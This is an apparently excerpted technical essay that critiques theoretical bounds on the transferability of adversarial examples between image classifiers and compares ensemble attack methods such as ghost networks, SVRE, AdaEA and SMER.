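For the search stuck at C, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the bound equals the error. On real networks, nobody knows $\eta$ exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times and reached similar losses, which suggests that $\eta$ is small for a single network, but every restart could have missed a higher maximum.

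A larger $\eta$ weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the example less transferable. With the original two surrogates, an attacker who stopped at B would have $\eta=0.5$ and a useless bound of 1.3, but a transferability error of zero. FGSM, which is weaker than I-FGSM on the surrogate but transfers better, may benefit from a larger $\eta$ in a similar way.

### Attack success rates and transfer rates

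A table of transfer results has a row for each adversarial example, a column for each model, and a 1 wherever the example fools the model and a 0 elsewhere. The attack success rate against a model is the average of its column. If the loss is 0 or 1, the population risk of an example is the average of its row. The transferability error also depends on how well the best perturbation of the same image would do, and the table may not contain that perturbation.

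Although $z^*$ usually can't be found, any example that transfers better than the one being evaluated gives a lower bound on that example's error. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 21.7% on the twelve models and defences other than its surrogate, while the augmentation attack OPS averaged 90.4% with the same surrogate, images and perturbation limit. If those twelve targets make up the whole distribution, the I-FGSM examples have an average transferability error of at least 0.687.

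In their experiments, Yao and colleagues take a higher attack success rate to mean a lower transferability error. That is reasonable if $L_P(z^*)$ stays fixed and the loss tracks how many models an example fools. Cross-entropy, a common training loss, does not always track this number. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation causes a loss of 10 on one model and 0.1 on nine others, for an average of 1.09. Another causes a loss of 1 on all ten. With two classes, a cross-entropy loss above about 0.69 means a wrong label, so the second perturbation fools every model and the first fools only one, yet the first counts as more transferable because its population risk is higher.

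Other definitions concern a single surrogate $F$ and a single target $G$. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, count an attack on an image as transferable if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the adversarial example $x'$. The transfer rate is then a joint probability over images:

$$\Pr\big[F(x)=G(x)=y,\ F(x')\ne y,\ G(x')\ne y\big].$$

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses a conditional probability instead:

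$$\Pr\big[G(x')\ne y\ \big|\ F(x)=G(x)=y,\ F(x')\ne y\big].$$

The change was made because the joint probability also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the surrogate, so it does not measure transfer alone.

The two definitions can rank attacks differently. Suppose both models label the same 90 of 100 images correctly. A weak attack fools the surrogate on 45 of those images, and 36 of the 45 examples also fool the target. Its joint rate is 0.36 and its conditional rate is 0.80. A stronger attack fools the surrogate on all 90 images and the target on 45 of them. Its joint rate is 0.45 and its conditional rate is 0.50. The stronger attack fools the target on more images, although a smaller share of its successes transfer.

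Neither rate includes a comparison with the best possible perturbation. An attack can therefore have a high transfer rate between two models but a large transferability error, if its examples fail on most other models and better examples exist.

### When a small error is misleading

Yao and colleagues interpret an error close to zero as good transferability, but the transferability is good only relative to $L_P(z^*)$. Suppose a defender made every model in the distribution robust, so that no perturbation within the limit fools any of them. With a loss of 0 or 1, $L_P(z^*)$ is then zero, and every example, including the unchanged image, has an error of zero.

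Yao and colleagues add in an appendix that the attacker needs a set of inputs with at least some complexity. If the inputs are so easy that every surrogate labels them correctly, the Rademacher complexity in their bound is zero, which on its own is ideal for the attacker, but $L_P(z^*)$ may then be small as well.

Errors at different perturbation limits are not comparable either. A larger $\epsilon$ adds candidates without removing any, so $L_P(z^*)$ cannot fall. Suppose the best perturbation at 4/255 fools 30% of models and the attacker finds it. At 16/255, the best one fools 90%, and the attacker finds one that fools 70%. The error rises from 0 to 0.2, although the attack fools more than twice as many models. The same problem affects comparisons between images, since some are easier to attack than others.

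### Do surrogates and targets share a distribution?

In Yao and colleagues' basic definitions, all the models share one parameter space. Read literally, this means they share a single architecture, because a ResNet and a transformer have different sets of weights. They argue that this setting matches many realistic attacks, and they also offer a broader version with a distribution over whole models instead of weights. Their example is a distribution over all low-risk models, which make few errors on clean data. Attackers and companies both want accurate models, so on this view the surrogates and the target all come from the same distribution.

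The low-risk condition is based on a lemma by Yang and colleagues. Suppose that two classifiers each have an error rate of at most $r$ on clean inputs, and that the attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most $\rho$. Then the two classifiers disagree on an attacked input with probability at most $2r+\rho$. On clean inputs they can disagree only when at least one is wrong, which has probability at most $2r$, and the attack adds at most $\rho$ to that probability.

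An attack that works can meet the condition on $\rho$ only if $\rho$ is large. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and an attack fools it 90% of the time without changing the true class of any image. The set of inputs it gets wrong has probability 0.05 before the attack and 0.90 after it, so $\rho$ must be at least 0.85. If the second classifier also has a 5% error rate, the lemma allows the two to disagree on up to 95% of attacked inputs. For two-class problems, Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often the attack can fail against the second classifier. With these numbers the limit is 1.05, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

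Even a strong version of the lemma would show only that two accurate models tend to agree, not that they come from the same distribution. There are many possible distributions over the set of low-risk models. An attacker who downloads convolutional networks and a company that deploys a transformer sample from different parts of that set. A different training set, or adversarial training, can separate their models further.

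The choice of distribution makes a large difference. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI-FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50 fooled the three other convolutional networks 49.6% of the time on average, but the four transformers only 22.8% of the time. The examples' average population risk is therefore about 0.50 under a uniform distribution over those three convolutional networks and 0.23 under a uniform distribution over the transformers.

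The factor-of-two lemma remains true if the targets have their own distribution $Q$, with population risk $L_Q$ in place of $L_P$. But the largest gap now includes the mismatch between the distributions:

$$\sup_{z'}|L_Q(z')-L_E(z')|\le \sup_{z'}|L_Q(z')-L_P(z')|+\sup_{z'}|L_P(z')-L_E(z')|.$$

Drawing more surrogates from the original distribution can shrink only the last term. In the comparison of convolutional networks with transformers, the average mismatch is about 0.27, so it is at least that large for some image. For that image, the lemma's bound would stay above 0.5 even if $L_E$ equaled $L_P$. Some PAC-Bayes bounds explicitly account for such a mismatch.

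A mismatch between the two groups of models increases the transferability error when the groups rank perturbations differently. If every perturbation instead fooled transformers 27 points less often than convolutional networks, the same perturbation would be best for both groups, and the attacker would lose nothing by choosing it on the wrong one. Average success rates are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

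Yao and colleagues' experiments go beyond the shared parameter space. In the main tests, the surrogates are small networks, either fully connected with one to three hidden layers or convolutional with one to three convolutional layers. The target is a ResNet-18, a much deeper network trained on the same dataset as the surrogates, so these experiments test a change of architecture but not of training data.

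## Vulnerability and diversity in ensemble attacks

If the distribution of models, the perturbation limit and the loss are fixed, the population risk of the best example is constant, so lowering the transferability error means raising $L_P(z)$. Yao and colleagues split $L_P(z)$ into how wrong the models are on average and how much they disagree. The split is correct, but it does not imply their conclusion that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

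### The decomposition

Take two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and models that output a real number whose sign is the predicted label. Let $\bar f=\mathbb E_\theta f(\theta;x)$ be the average prediction on the perturbed input $x$. With squared loss, adding and subtracting $\bar f$ gives

$$L_P(z)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[(f(\theta;x)-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)\big]^2.$$

Expanding the square produces three terms. The first is the variance of the predictions, and the second is $(\bar f-y)^2$, which does not depend on $\theta$. The third is $2(\bar f-y)\,\mathbb E_\theta[f(\theta;x)-\bar f]$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. Therefore

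$$L_P(z)=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta;x)}_{\text{diversity}},$$

and the transferability error is $L_P(z^*)$ minus these two terms. The same algebra splits the empirical risk $L_E(z)$ into the loss of the surrogates' average prediction and the variance among the surrogates.

This is the bias–variance decomposition from statistics. It splits the expected squared error on a test case, for the same kind of model trained on many random samples, into squared bias, variance and any noise in the label. Vulnerability is the squared bias at the perturbed input. An attacker tries to increase both squared bias and variance, the two terms a modeller tries to reduce.

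Yao and colleagues argue that the equation creates a trade-off between vulnerability and diversity, but it does so only if their sum is fixed. Otherwise, both can rise together. For example, if three models' outputs on an input with label $+1$ change from 0, 0 and 0 to 0, −2 and −4, vulnerability rises from 1 to 9 and diversity from 0 to 2.67.

### When more diversity fools fewer models

Squared loss, like cross-entropy, does not always increase with the number of models an example fools. Three sets of outputs for an input with label $+1$ show this.

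| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| +1, −1, −3 | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 2 of 3 |
| +3, +3, +3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows have the same vulnerability. The second has more diversity and a larger loss but fools one fewer model. In the third row, every model is right, and the loss is high only because squared loss penalises an output above $+1$ as much as one equally far below it.

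Limiting the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 removes both problems, but it also removes the case for diversity. The largest possible loss is then 4, and an example reaches it only if every model outputs −1, which means zero variance. If the models output only $+1$ or $-1$ and the example fools a share $p$ of them, the decomposition becomes

$$4p=4p^2+4p(1-p).$$

Diversity in the models' outputs rises until the adversarial example fools half the models, then falls to zero as it fools the rest. An attacker who can fool more than half the models should therefore want less diversity.

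### The version for cross-entropy

Yao and colleagues also prove a version for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the label puts all its weight on one class, this is the usual cross-entropy loss. For models that output probability vectors $f_1,\dots,f_N$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N KL(y\,\|\,f_i)=KL(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N KL(\bar f\,\|\,f_i).$$

Here $\bar f$ is a geometric mean. Its value for each class is the $N$th root of the product of the $N$ probabilities, rescaled so that the values for all classes add up to 1. The last term replaces the variance.

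Suppose there are two classes and two models, one giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their combined prediction is 0.5. The vulnerability is 0.69 and the diversity is 0.51, which add up to an average loss of 1.20. If both models instead give the correct class a probability of 0.3, the average loss is still 1.20 but the diversity is zero, and the adversarial example fools both models instead of one.

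In this version, averaging the logits of several surrogate networks and then converting them into probabilities gives exactly $\bar f$. An attack on averaged logits therefore maximises vulnerability alone, while an attack on averaged losses maximises the sum of vulnerability and diversity. Attacks on averaged logits nevertheless transferred better in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

A likely reason is that cross-entropy has a small gradient when a model is confidently right. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging the losses gives the fooled model's logit gradient nine times the weight of the gradient from the model that still classifies correctly, which increases the disagreement between them. Averaging the logits weights the two models equally.

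### The variance is not over the attacker's surrogates

The variance in the transferability error formula is taken over the whole distribution of models. The attacker's choice of surrogates affects this variance only indirectly, by changing which adversarial example the attack finds. More variance among the surrogates raises $L_E$, but $L_E$ can be high even for an example that transfers poorly.

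If one instead treats a more varied ensemble as a sample from a more varied distribution, $L_P(z^*)$ is no longer constant. Suppose that under the old distribution the attack finds an example with outputs of −1, −1 and −1, and no example within the limit does better, so the error is zero. Under the new distribution, the attack finds one with outputs of $+1$, −1 and −3, but another example would produce −3, −3 and −3, with a loss of 16. Diversity has risen by 2.67 and vulnerability is unchanged, but the error has risen from 0 to 9.33.

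### The 54-model experiment

Yao and colleagues measured both terms on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained 54 models, combining the six small architectures described earlier with three types of input transformation and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The target was again the ResNet-18. They ran MI-FGSM for 20 steps instead of the usual ten and recorded the success rate, the squared error and the variance of the predictions, using the correct class's logit as the prediction.

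On all three datasets, the success rate and the loss rose with the number of steps. The variance was about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance rose and then fell, as the formula for outputs of $+1$ and $-1$ predicts when an attack eventually fools most of the models. But logits are not limited to that range, and CIFAR-10 did not follow this pattern. Its variance kept rising for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, it fell with weak weight decay and rose with strong weight decay.

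Yao and colleagues then enlarged the ensemble to as many as 18 models, starting with fully connected networks and adding convolutional ones. The success rate rose as the ensemble grew, as did vulnerability and diversity on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell, but because diversity was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability, this had little effect on the loss.

These results show that nearly all of the loss came from vulnerability. They can't confirm the decomposition, because it is an algebraic identity. They are weak evidence for choosing diverse surrogates, because the experiment never changed diversity alone. Adding convolutional networks to a fully connected ensemble also makes it larger and more like the convolutional target.

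Differences between surrogates can still matter when the variance is small. A varied ensemble may lead the search to an example that makes unseen models more wrong on average, and that benefit would appear as vulnerability rather than diversity.

### Attacks that add different surrogates

Yao and colleagues point out that researchers give opposite advice about diversity. Some try to increase it by making many surrogates from a single trained network.

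Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, do this by randomly disturbing the network's internal signals. In a ResNet, they multiply the signal in each skip connection (a shortcut past a block of layers) by a random factor close to 1. In networks without such shortcuts, they switch off random units throughout. They choose the size of the disturbance so that accuracy drops by about 10%. Each step of the attack uses a new variant, called a ghost network, so a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as one on the original network.

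Ensembles of ghost networks improved transfer, even though a single ghost network was a worse surrogate than the original network. With I-FGSM and a ResNet-50, the average success rate on unseen networks was 16.3% for the original, 8.4% for a single ghost network, and 23.4% for ten ghost networks used in turn. Using ten new ones at every step, 100 in all, raised the rate to 35.9% but took ten times as much computation.

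Li, Bai and colleagues also compared ghost networks with separately trained networks. An attack on three separately trained ResNet-50s succeeded 33.6% of the time across nine test networks. An attack on 30 ghost networks made from one of the three succeeded 38.3% of the time, using the same amount of computation. Making the 30 from all three raised the rate to 41.1%, so separate training still helped a little.

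In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead vary the weights, sampling new ones during the attack from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the trained weights. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised I-FGSM's average success rate on six other networks from 43.1% to 57.4%. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) combines this kind of sampling with altered copies of the input.

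Without further training, the success rate peaked at $\sigma=0.012$ and was lower when the samples were spread either less or more widely. Li, Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the network so that models with nearby weights would also have a low loss, and the success rate rose to 79.0%. At $\sigma=0.009$, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the worst of 100 sampled models from 90.6% to 91.9%. Changing the models around the trained weights therefore helped more than just spreading the samples more widely.

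### Attacks that change how gradients combine

Other attacks take the surrogates as given and combine their gradients differently. SVRE, described earlier, corrects each surrogate's gradient towards the ensemble average. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) also tries to reduce disagreement, using a two-part attack called AdaEA.

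The first part sets the surrogates' weights. AdaEA takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the resulting loss on the other surrogates. Surrogates whose steps work well on the others receive more weight. The second part filters the combined gradient. At each pixel, AdaEA averages the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, the filter sets the combined gradient to zero, so the pixel does not change in that step.

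Chen and colleagues tested the weights and the filter on CIFAR-10, using two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates. The plain ensemble attack succeeded 27.3% of the time on average. Adding only the weights raised this to 39.8%, adding only the filter raised it to 42.4%, and adding both raised it to 44.8%. The filter helped most against transformers, where it nearly doubled the success rate, from 23.9% to 47.6%. On ImageNet, the full attack's success rate was only three percentage points higher than the plain attack's.

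Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that reducing disagreement discards useful information, especially when the surrogates or targets have different architectures. Their attack, SMER, works on one randomly chosen surrogate at a time. With $M$ surrogates it takes $4M$ small steps, visiting every surrogate in each round of $M$, and uses the accumulated gradient for the real step. During the attack, it also adjusts the surrogates' weights with a reinforcement-learning rule that rewards a high loss on the ensemble.

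### Three properties with one name

These researchers use "diversity" to mean different properties. Yao and colleagues' decomposition uses the variance of the outputs. SVRE and the AdaEA filter act on differences between gradients. A third property is whether the models' parameters are statistically independent, which affects how much information each extra surrogate adds.

The variance of models' outputs does not determine whether their gradients align. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, both equal to −1, and its label is $+1$. One model outputs $a$ and another outputs $b$. Both outputs are −1, so their variance is zero, but the gradients are perpendicular because each model depends on a different pixel. If the second model instead outputs $a-2$, the outputs are −1 and −3, so their variance is 1, but the gradients of the loss point in the same direction.

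Independence between two models does not determine how much their outputs differ. If someone draws a weight $w$ at random and gives a second model the weight $-w$, the second model depends completely on the first, yet their outputs are always opposite. Two separate training runs can be independent and still produce nearly identical classifiers.

Ghost networks are a practical case in which all the models share one network's trained weights, so they are far less independent than separately trained networks. But Li, Bai and colleagues found that ghost networks' output probabilities differed from each other at least about as much as those of separately trained ResNet-50s, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They measured this on clean images, whereas the decomposition concerns outputs on adversarial examples.

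Yao and colleagues suspect that models with very different outputs also tend to have different gradients, but they leave the connection to future research. They suggest that attacks such as SVRE and AdaEA accept less diversity in exchange for more vulnerability. This may be true, but it does not follow from their decomposition, because making gradients agree does not necessarily reduce the variance of the outputs.

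### How much of the dispute remains

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the choice of surrogates from the method of combining them. An attacker can get varied surrogates from ghost networks or sampled weights, then filter out conflicting gradients when combining them.

Chen and colleagues' own results support using varied surrogates in an attack that filters. AdaEA fooled transformers 13.6% of the time with three convolutional surrogates and 51.0% of the time with two convolutional networks and two transformers. Its success on convolutional targets fell from 56.8% to 42.9%, but the fall came entirely from one target, BiT-101. The convolutional ensemble included a smaller version of BiT-101, which the mixed ensemble lacked. The rates on the other two convolutional targets hardly changed. Having a surrogate that resembles the target may therefore matter more than variety itself.

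Researchers still disagree about whether an attack should reduce differences between the gradients of a given set of surrogates. SVRE and SMER allow a fairly close comparison because both take small steps on one random surrogate at a time. SVRE corrects each gradient towards the average, while SMER leaves the gradients uncorrected and adjusts the surrogates' weights.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested the same attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*. The table gives average success rates from both studies with I-FGSM as the underlying attack. The rates are not comparable between studies because the set-ups differ.

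| Attack | Tang and colleagues, convolutional targets | Tang and colleagues, transformers | Zou and colleagues, convolutional targets | Zou and colleagues, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 61.7% | 55.8% | 27.6% | 20.3% |
| SVRE | 67.1% | 49.3% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| AdaEA | 75.3% | 75.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| SMER | 79.0% | 75.6% | 38.7% | 32.6% |

In both studies, SVRE did better than the plain attack against convolutional networks and worse against transformers. SMER did better than SVRE in every column. These results fit Tang and colleagues' view that pulling gradients towards the average hurts transferability when architectures differ, although SMER's changing weights may explain part of its lead.

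The comparison between AdaEA and SMER is less clear. AdaEA does better on convolutional targets in Zou and colleagues' tests, but the two perform almost equally on transformers in Tang and colleagues' tests. Both attacks also adjust how much weight each surrogate gets, which is why *ViT EnsembleAttack* (2025) groups them together. In Chen and colleagues' test, this weighting alone produced most of AdaEA's gain, so AdaEA's success is not clear evidence that reducing disagreement helps.

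It is also unclear whether SVRE and AdaEA reduce disagreement in practice. Tang and colleagues measured how far each attack's gradient departed from the ensemble's average gradient. The departure grew during the attack for SVRE, AdaEA and SMER, and it grew most for SMER. This measure describes an attack's direction, so two attacks can differ on it even if their surrogates disagree equally.

More recent attacks try to keep both variety and a stable direction. Zou and colleagues compute one set of gradients from the image regions that most influence each surrogate's decision and another with those regions masked by noise, then merge the two. Their attack beat AdaEA by an average of 15.0 points and SMER by 9.6. It also rescales gradients inside the networks, so these margins cannot be attributed only to combining variety with stability.

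Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model*, found that surrogates with moderately similar gradients work best. Extra surrogates add little if their gradients are too similar, and gradients that are too different cancel out. The attack designs a surface texture for an object, such as a vehicle, to fool object detectors. A texture gives the attacker less freedom than the pixels of a digital image, so conflicts between gradients may do more harm, and the best degree of similarity may be different for image classifiers.

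## Bounds for surrogate models that are not independent

The decomposition into vulnerability and diversity concerns an example's loss over the whole distribution of models, but an attacker has only a few surrogates. By the factor-of-two lemma, the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the population risk $L_P$ and the empirical risk $L_E$. Standard bounds on this gap assume independent samples, but surrogates are often dependent, as with ghost networks, which all come from one trained network. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a bound that allows dependence and adds a penalty for it. Their theorem is correct, but the published proof contains an error, and the bound is far too loose to predict how well a real attack transfers.

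### Rademacher complexity with models in place of data

Ordinary Rademacher complexity gives each data point a random sign and looks for the classifier whose losses best match the signs. Yao and colleagues give the signs to the surrogates and search over inputs:

$$\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(f(\theta_i;x),y)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal Z$ is the set of candidate inputs with their labels. The expectation runs only over the signs, with the surrogates held fixed, so this is an empirical complexity.

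The signs split the surrogates at random into a plus group and a minus group. The supremum is largest when some input fools every surrogate in the plus group and none in the minus group. If every split has such an input and the loss is 0 or 1, the complexity is 1/2, the maximum. An attacker who can adjust every pixel against four networks can probably fool any subset of them without fooling the rest, so the complexity may well be close to the maximum for small ensembles.

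For linear surrogates $f_i(x)=\langle w_i,x\rangle$, with weights of norm at most $C$ and inputs of norm at most $B$, the earlier calculation for linear classifiers works with weights and inputs exchanged. The best input points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_iw_i$, the cross terms in the squared length of that sum again vanish on average, and

$$\mathcal R_N\le\frac{BC}{\sqrt N}.$$

This applies to the models' outputs and to any loss that changes by at most one unit per unit of output, such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$.

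The cross terms vanish because the signs are independent of each other, whether or not the surrogates are. The formula is therefore the same for $N$ copies of one model as for $N$ unrelated models, and the penalty for dependence must come from elsewhere in the theorem.

Considering only inputs within the perturbation limit tightens the linear bound. The clean image is the same for every choice of signs, so it contributes nothing on average, and $\epsilon$ replaces $B$ if $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean norm of the perturbation. For an image of norm 30 and a perturbation of norm at most 1.5, the bound becomes 20 times smaller.

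For networks with $l$ layers, Yao and colleagues give

$$\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{(2\ln2)\,l}+1\big)BT}{\sqrt N}.$$

Each layer contributes to $T$ the largest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that any surrogate has in that layer, and $T$ is the product of these norms. It grows quickly. With three layers of norm 3, inputs of norm 30 and 18 surrogates, the bound is about 580, although the complexity cannot exceed 1/2 if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

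The printed proof of this formula has a gap because it averages over the signs as if the first-layer weights were fixed, even though those weights are chosen after the signs are known. The result is still true, because an inequality for vector-valued functions that Andreas Maurer proved in 2016 gives the smaller bound $\sqrt2\,BT/\sqrt N$, which depends on the number of layers only through $T$.

### The theorem and its penalty for dependence

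Let $J$ be the joint distribution of the $N$ surrogates, and let $\Pi$ be the distribution they would have if each were an independent draw from $\mathcal P_\Theta$. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$. For any $\alpha>1$, with $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, Yao and colleagues' theorem is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$TE(z,\epsilon)\le4\,\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma}{N}\left(\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}}{\delta}+\frac1\alpha\ln H_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)\right)}.$$

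The first term measures how freely an input can fool some surrogates and spare others. The second allows for an unlucky draw of surrogates, and it contains the Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$, which measures how far the surrogates are from being independent. For discrete distributions,

$$H_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)=\sum_a\Pi(a)\left(\frac{J(a)}{\Pi(a)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible combinations of surrogates. The integral is 1 if the surrogates are independent and larger otherwise.

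Suppose two surrogates are always the same model, either A or B with equal probability. The combinations (A, A) and (B, B) each have probability 1/2 under $J$ and 1/4 under $\Pi$, a ratio of 2. The other two combinations have probability 0 under $J$, so they contribute nothing to the integral. With $\alpha=2$, the integral is $2\times\frac14\times2^2=2$.

The second term is easier to read in terms of the Rényi divergence, $D_\alpha=\ln H_\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which is zero for independent surrogates. It then becomes

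$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{18}{N}\left(\gamma\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}}{\delta}+D_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)\right)}.$$

Adding surrogates therefore drives this term to zero only if the divergence grows more slowly than the number of surrogates.

### How many surrogates the theorem needs

Even when the surrogates are independent, the bound is informative only if there are many of them. The loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, so the transferability error can't exceed $\beta$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about $13.05\beta/\sqrt N$, which is $3.08\beta$ for 18 surrogates, the largest ensemble in Yao and colleagues' main experiments. The second term falls below $\beta$ only when $N\ge 171$, and the bound also includes the complexity term.

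This is partly due to the choice $\alpha=2$, which Yao and colleagues use in their example. If the surrogates are independent, the Hellinger integral is 1 for every $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large. In that limit, the second term is $2.25\beta$ for $N=18$ surrogates and falls below $\beta$ once $N$ reaches 92.

At the opposite extreme, all $N$ surrogates are copies of one model, which someone drew uniformly from $t$ possible models. Each combination of identical models has probability $1/t$ under $J$ and $1/t^N$ under $\Pi$. The ratio is $t^{N-1}$, and there are $t$ such combinations, so

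$$H_2(J\,\|\,\Pi)=t\cdot t^{-N}\cdot t^{2(N-1)}=t^{N-1}.$$

The divergence $D_\alpha$ is $(N-1)\ln t$ for every $\alpha$. As $N$ grows, the second term approaches $\beta\sqrt{18\ln t}$, which is $3.53\beta$ for two possible models and larger for more models. No choice of $\alpha$ makes it shrink to zero, which is reasonable because extra copies add no information.

But the penalty can also persist when dependence does little harm. Suppose again that there are two models, A and B, and that each surrogate is the same as the previous one with probability 0.6 and the other model with probability 0.4. In a long sequence, about half the surrogates are A and half are B, so $L_E$ approaches $L_P$, but the theorem's second term does not approach zero.

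| Surrogates drawn from two models | $D_2$ | Second term for large $N$, with $\alpha=2$ | Does $L_E$ approach $L_P$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Repeat the previous one with probability 0.6 | $0.039(N-1)$ | $0.84\beta$ | Yes |
| All copies of one model | $0.693(N-1)$ | $3.53\beta$ | No |

For the middle row, values of $\alpha$ close to 1 lower the limit to about $0.60\beta$, but not further.

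### How the proof handles dependence

The proof starts from the lemma's three brackets and drops the middle one. The remaining expression is at most the largest value of $L_P-L_E$ plus the largest value of $L_E-L_P$. We denote either of these largest values by $\Phi$. Replacing one surrogate changes the average loss on any input by at most $\beta/N$, so it also changes $\Phi$ by at most $\beta/N$.

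For independent surrogates, McDiarmid's inequality then keeps $\Phi$ close to its average. It extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity that changes only slightly when one of its inputs changes. Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*, generalise it to dependent variables. They treat the variables as if they were independent and then pay for the pretence. For any event $E$, Hölder's inequality gives

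$$J(E)\le\Pi(E)^{1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If an event has probability one in a million under independence and $H_2=100$, then with $\alpha=2$ its true probability is at most $0.001\times10$, or 1%. A rare event stays fairly rare as long as dependence does not concentrate too much probability on it. Applying this to the event that $\Phi$ strays from its average by at least $s$ gives

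$$J\big(|\Phi-\mathbb E_\Pi\Phi|\ge s\big)\le2^{1/\gamma}\exp\left(-\frac{2Ns^2}{\gamma\beta^2}\right)H_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The average here is the one for independent surrogates, $\mathbb E_\Pi\Phi$, even though the actual surrogates follow $J$.

The next step, symmetrisation, bounds the average of $\Phi$ by twice the average complexity. As in the ordinary Rademacher bound, the proof uses a hypothetical second sample, but it swaps individual surrogates between the two samples instead of data points.

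Finally, the proof uses the concentration inequality again to replace the average complexity with the complexity of the actual surrogates. Let $s$ be the deviation that has probability at most $\delta/4$. Then $\Phi$ is at most $2\mathcal R_N+3s$. The theorem uses this bound for both versions of $\Phi$, which gives $4\mathcal R_N+6s$ and explains the factor of 18. Yao and colleagues say their constants are larger than those in standard generalisation bounds because they use the concentration inequality several times.

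A shorter argument improves the constants for independent surrogates. The most transferable example $z^*$ depends on the distribution of models but not on which surrogates the attacker happens to draw. Hoeffding's inequality therefore covers the bracket at $z^*$, and only the bracket at the attacker's own example needs a bound over all inputs. The result is

$$TE(z,\epsilon)\le2\,\mathcal R_N(\mathcal Z)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}.$$

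With $\delta=0.05$, the last term is $1.35\beta$ for 18 surrogates and falls below $\beta$ once $N$ reaches 33. That is far fewer surrogates than 171, but still several times more than most attacks use.

### An error in the symmetrisation step

Yao and colleagues take the averages under $J$, where the surrogates may be dependent. But swapping a single surrogate between two sets leaves their joint distribution unchanged only if the surrogates within each set are independent. Suppose the surrogates in each set are always copies of one another. If the two sets are (A, A) and (B, B), swapping their first surrogates gives (B, A) and (A, B), neither of which can occur.

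The inequality this step is meant to prove can also be false. The counterexample and repair below are not from Yao and colleagues.

Suppose there are two equally likely models, A and B, and two inputs. Input $a$ causes a loss of $\beta$ on A and zero on B, while input $b$ does the reverse. Both inputs have a population risk of $\beta/2$. If all $N$ surrogates are copies of A, the empirical risk is $\beta$ for $a$ and zero for $b$, so the largest gap between empirical and population risk is $\beta/2$ in either direction. The same holds if they are all copies of B, so the expected largest gap is $\beta/2$ for every $N$.

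The complexity, however, shrinks as $N$ grows. When all the surrogates are copies of A, the supremum in its definition is $\beta$ times the average sign if that average is positive, and zero otherwise, so the complexity is about $0.4\beta/\sqrt N$. For 100 surrogates, twice the complexity is about $0.08\beta$, well below the expected gap of $0.5\beta$ that it should bound. The inequality already fails for four surrogates.

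In this example every input transfers equally well, so the transferability error is zero. The error becomes positive if we add an input $c$ with a loss of $0.9\beta$ on both models. An attacker with copies of A still picks $a$, whose population risk is $0.5\beta$, although $c$ would reach $0.9\beta$. The error is then $0.4\beta$ however many copies the attacker has, while the complexity is the same as before. A theorem without a penalty for dependence would therefore be false. With $\alpha=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the version for independent surrogates would imply an error below $0.4\beta$ once there were 1,400 copies.

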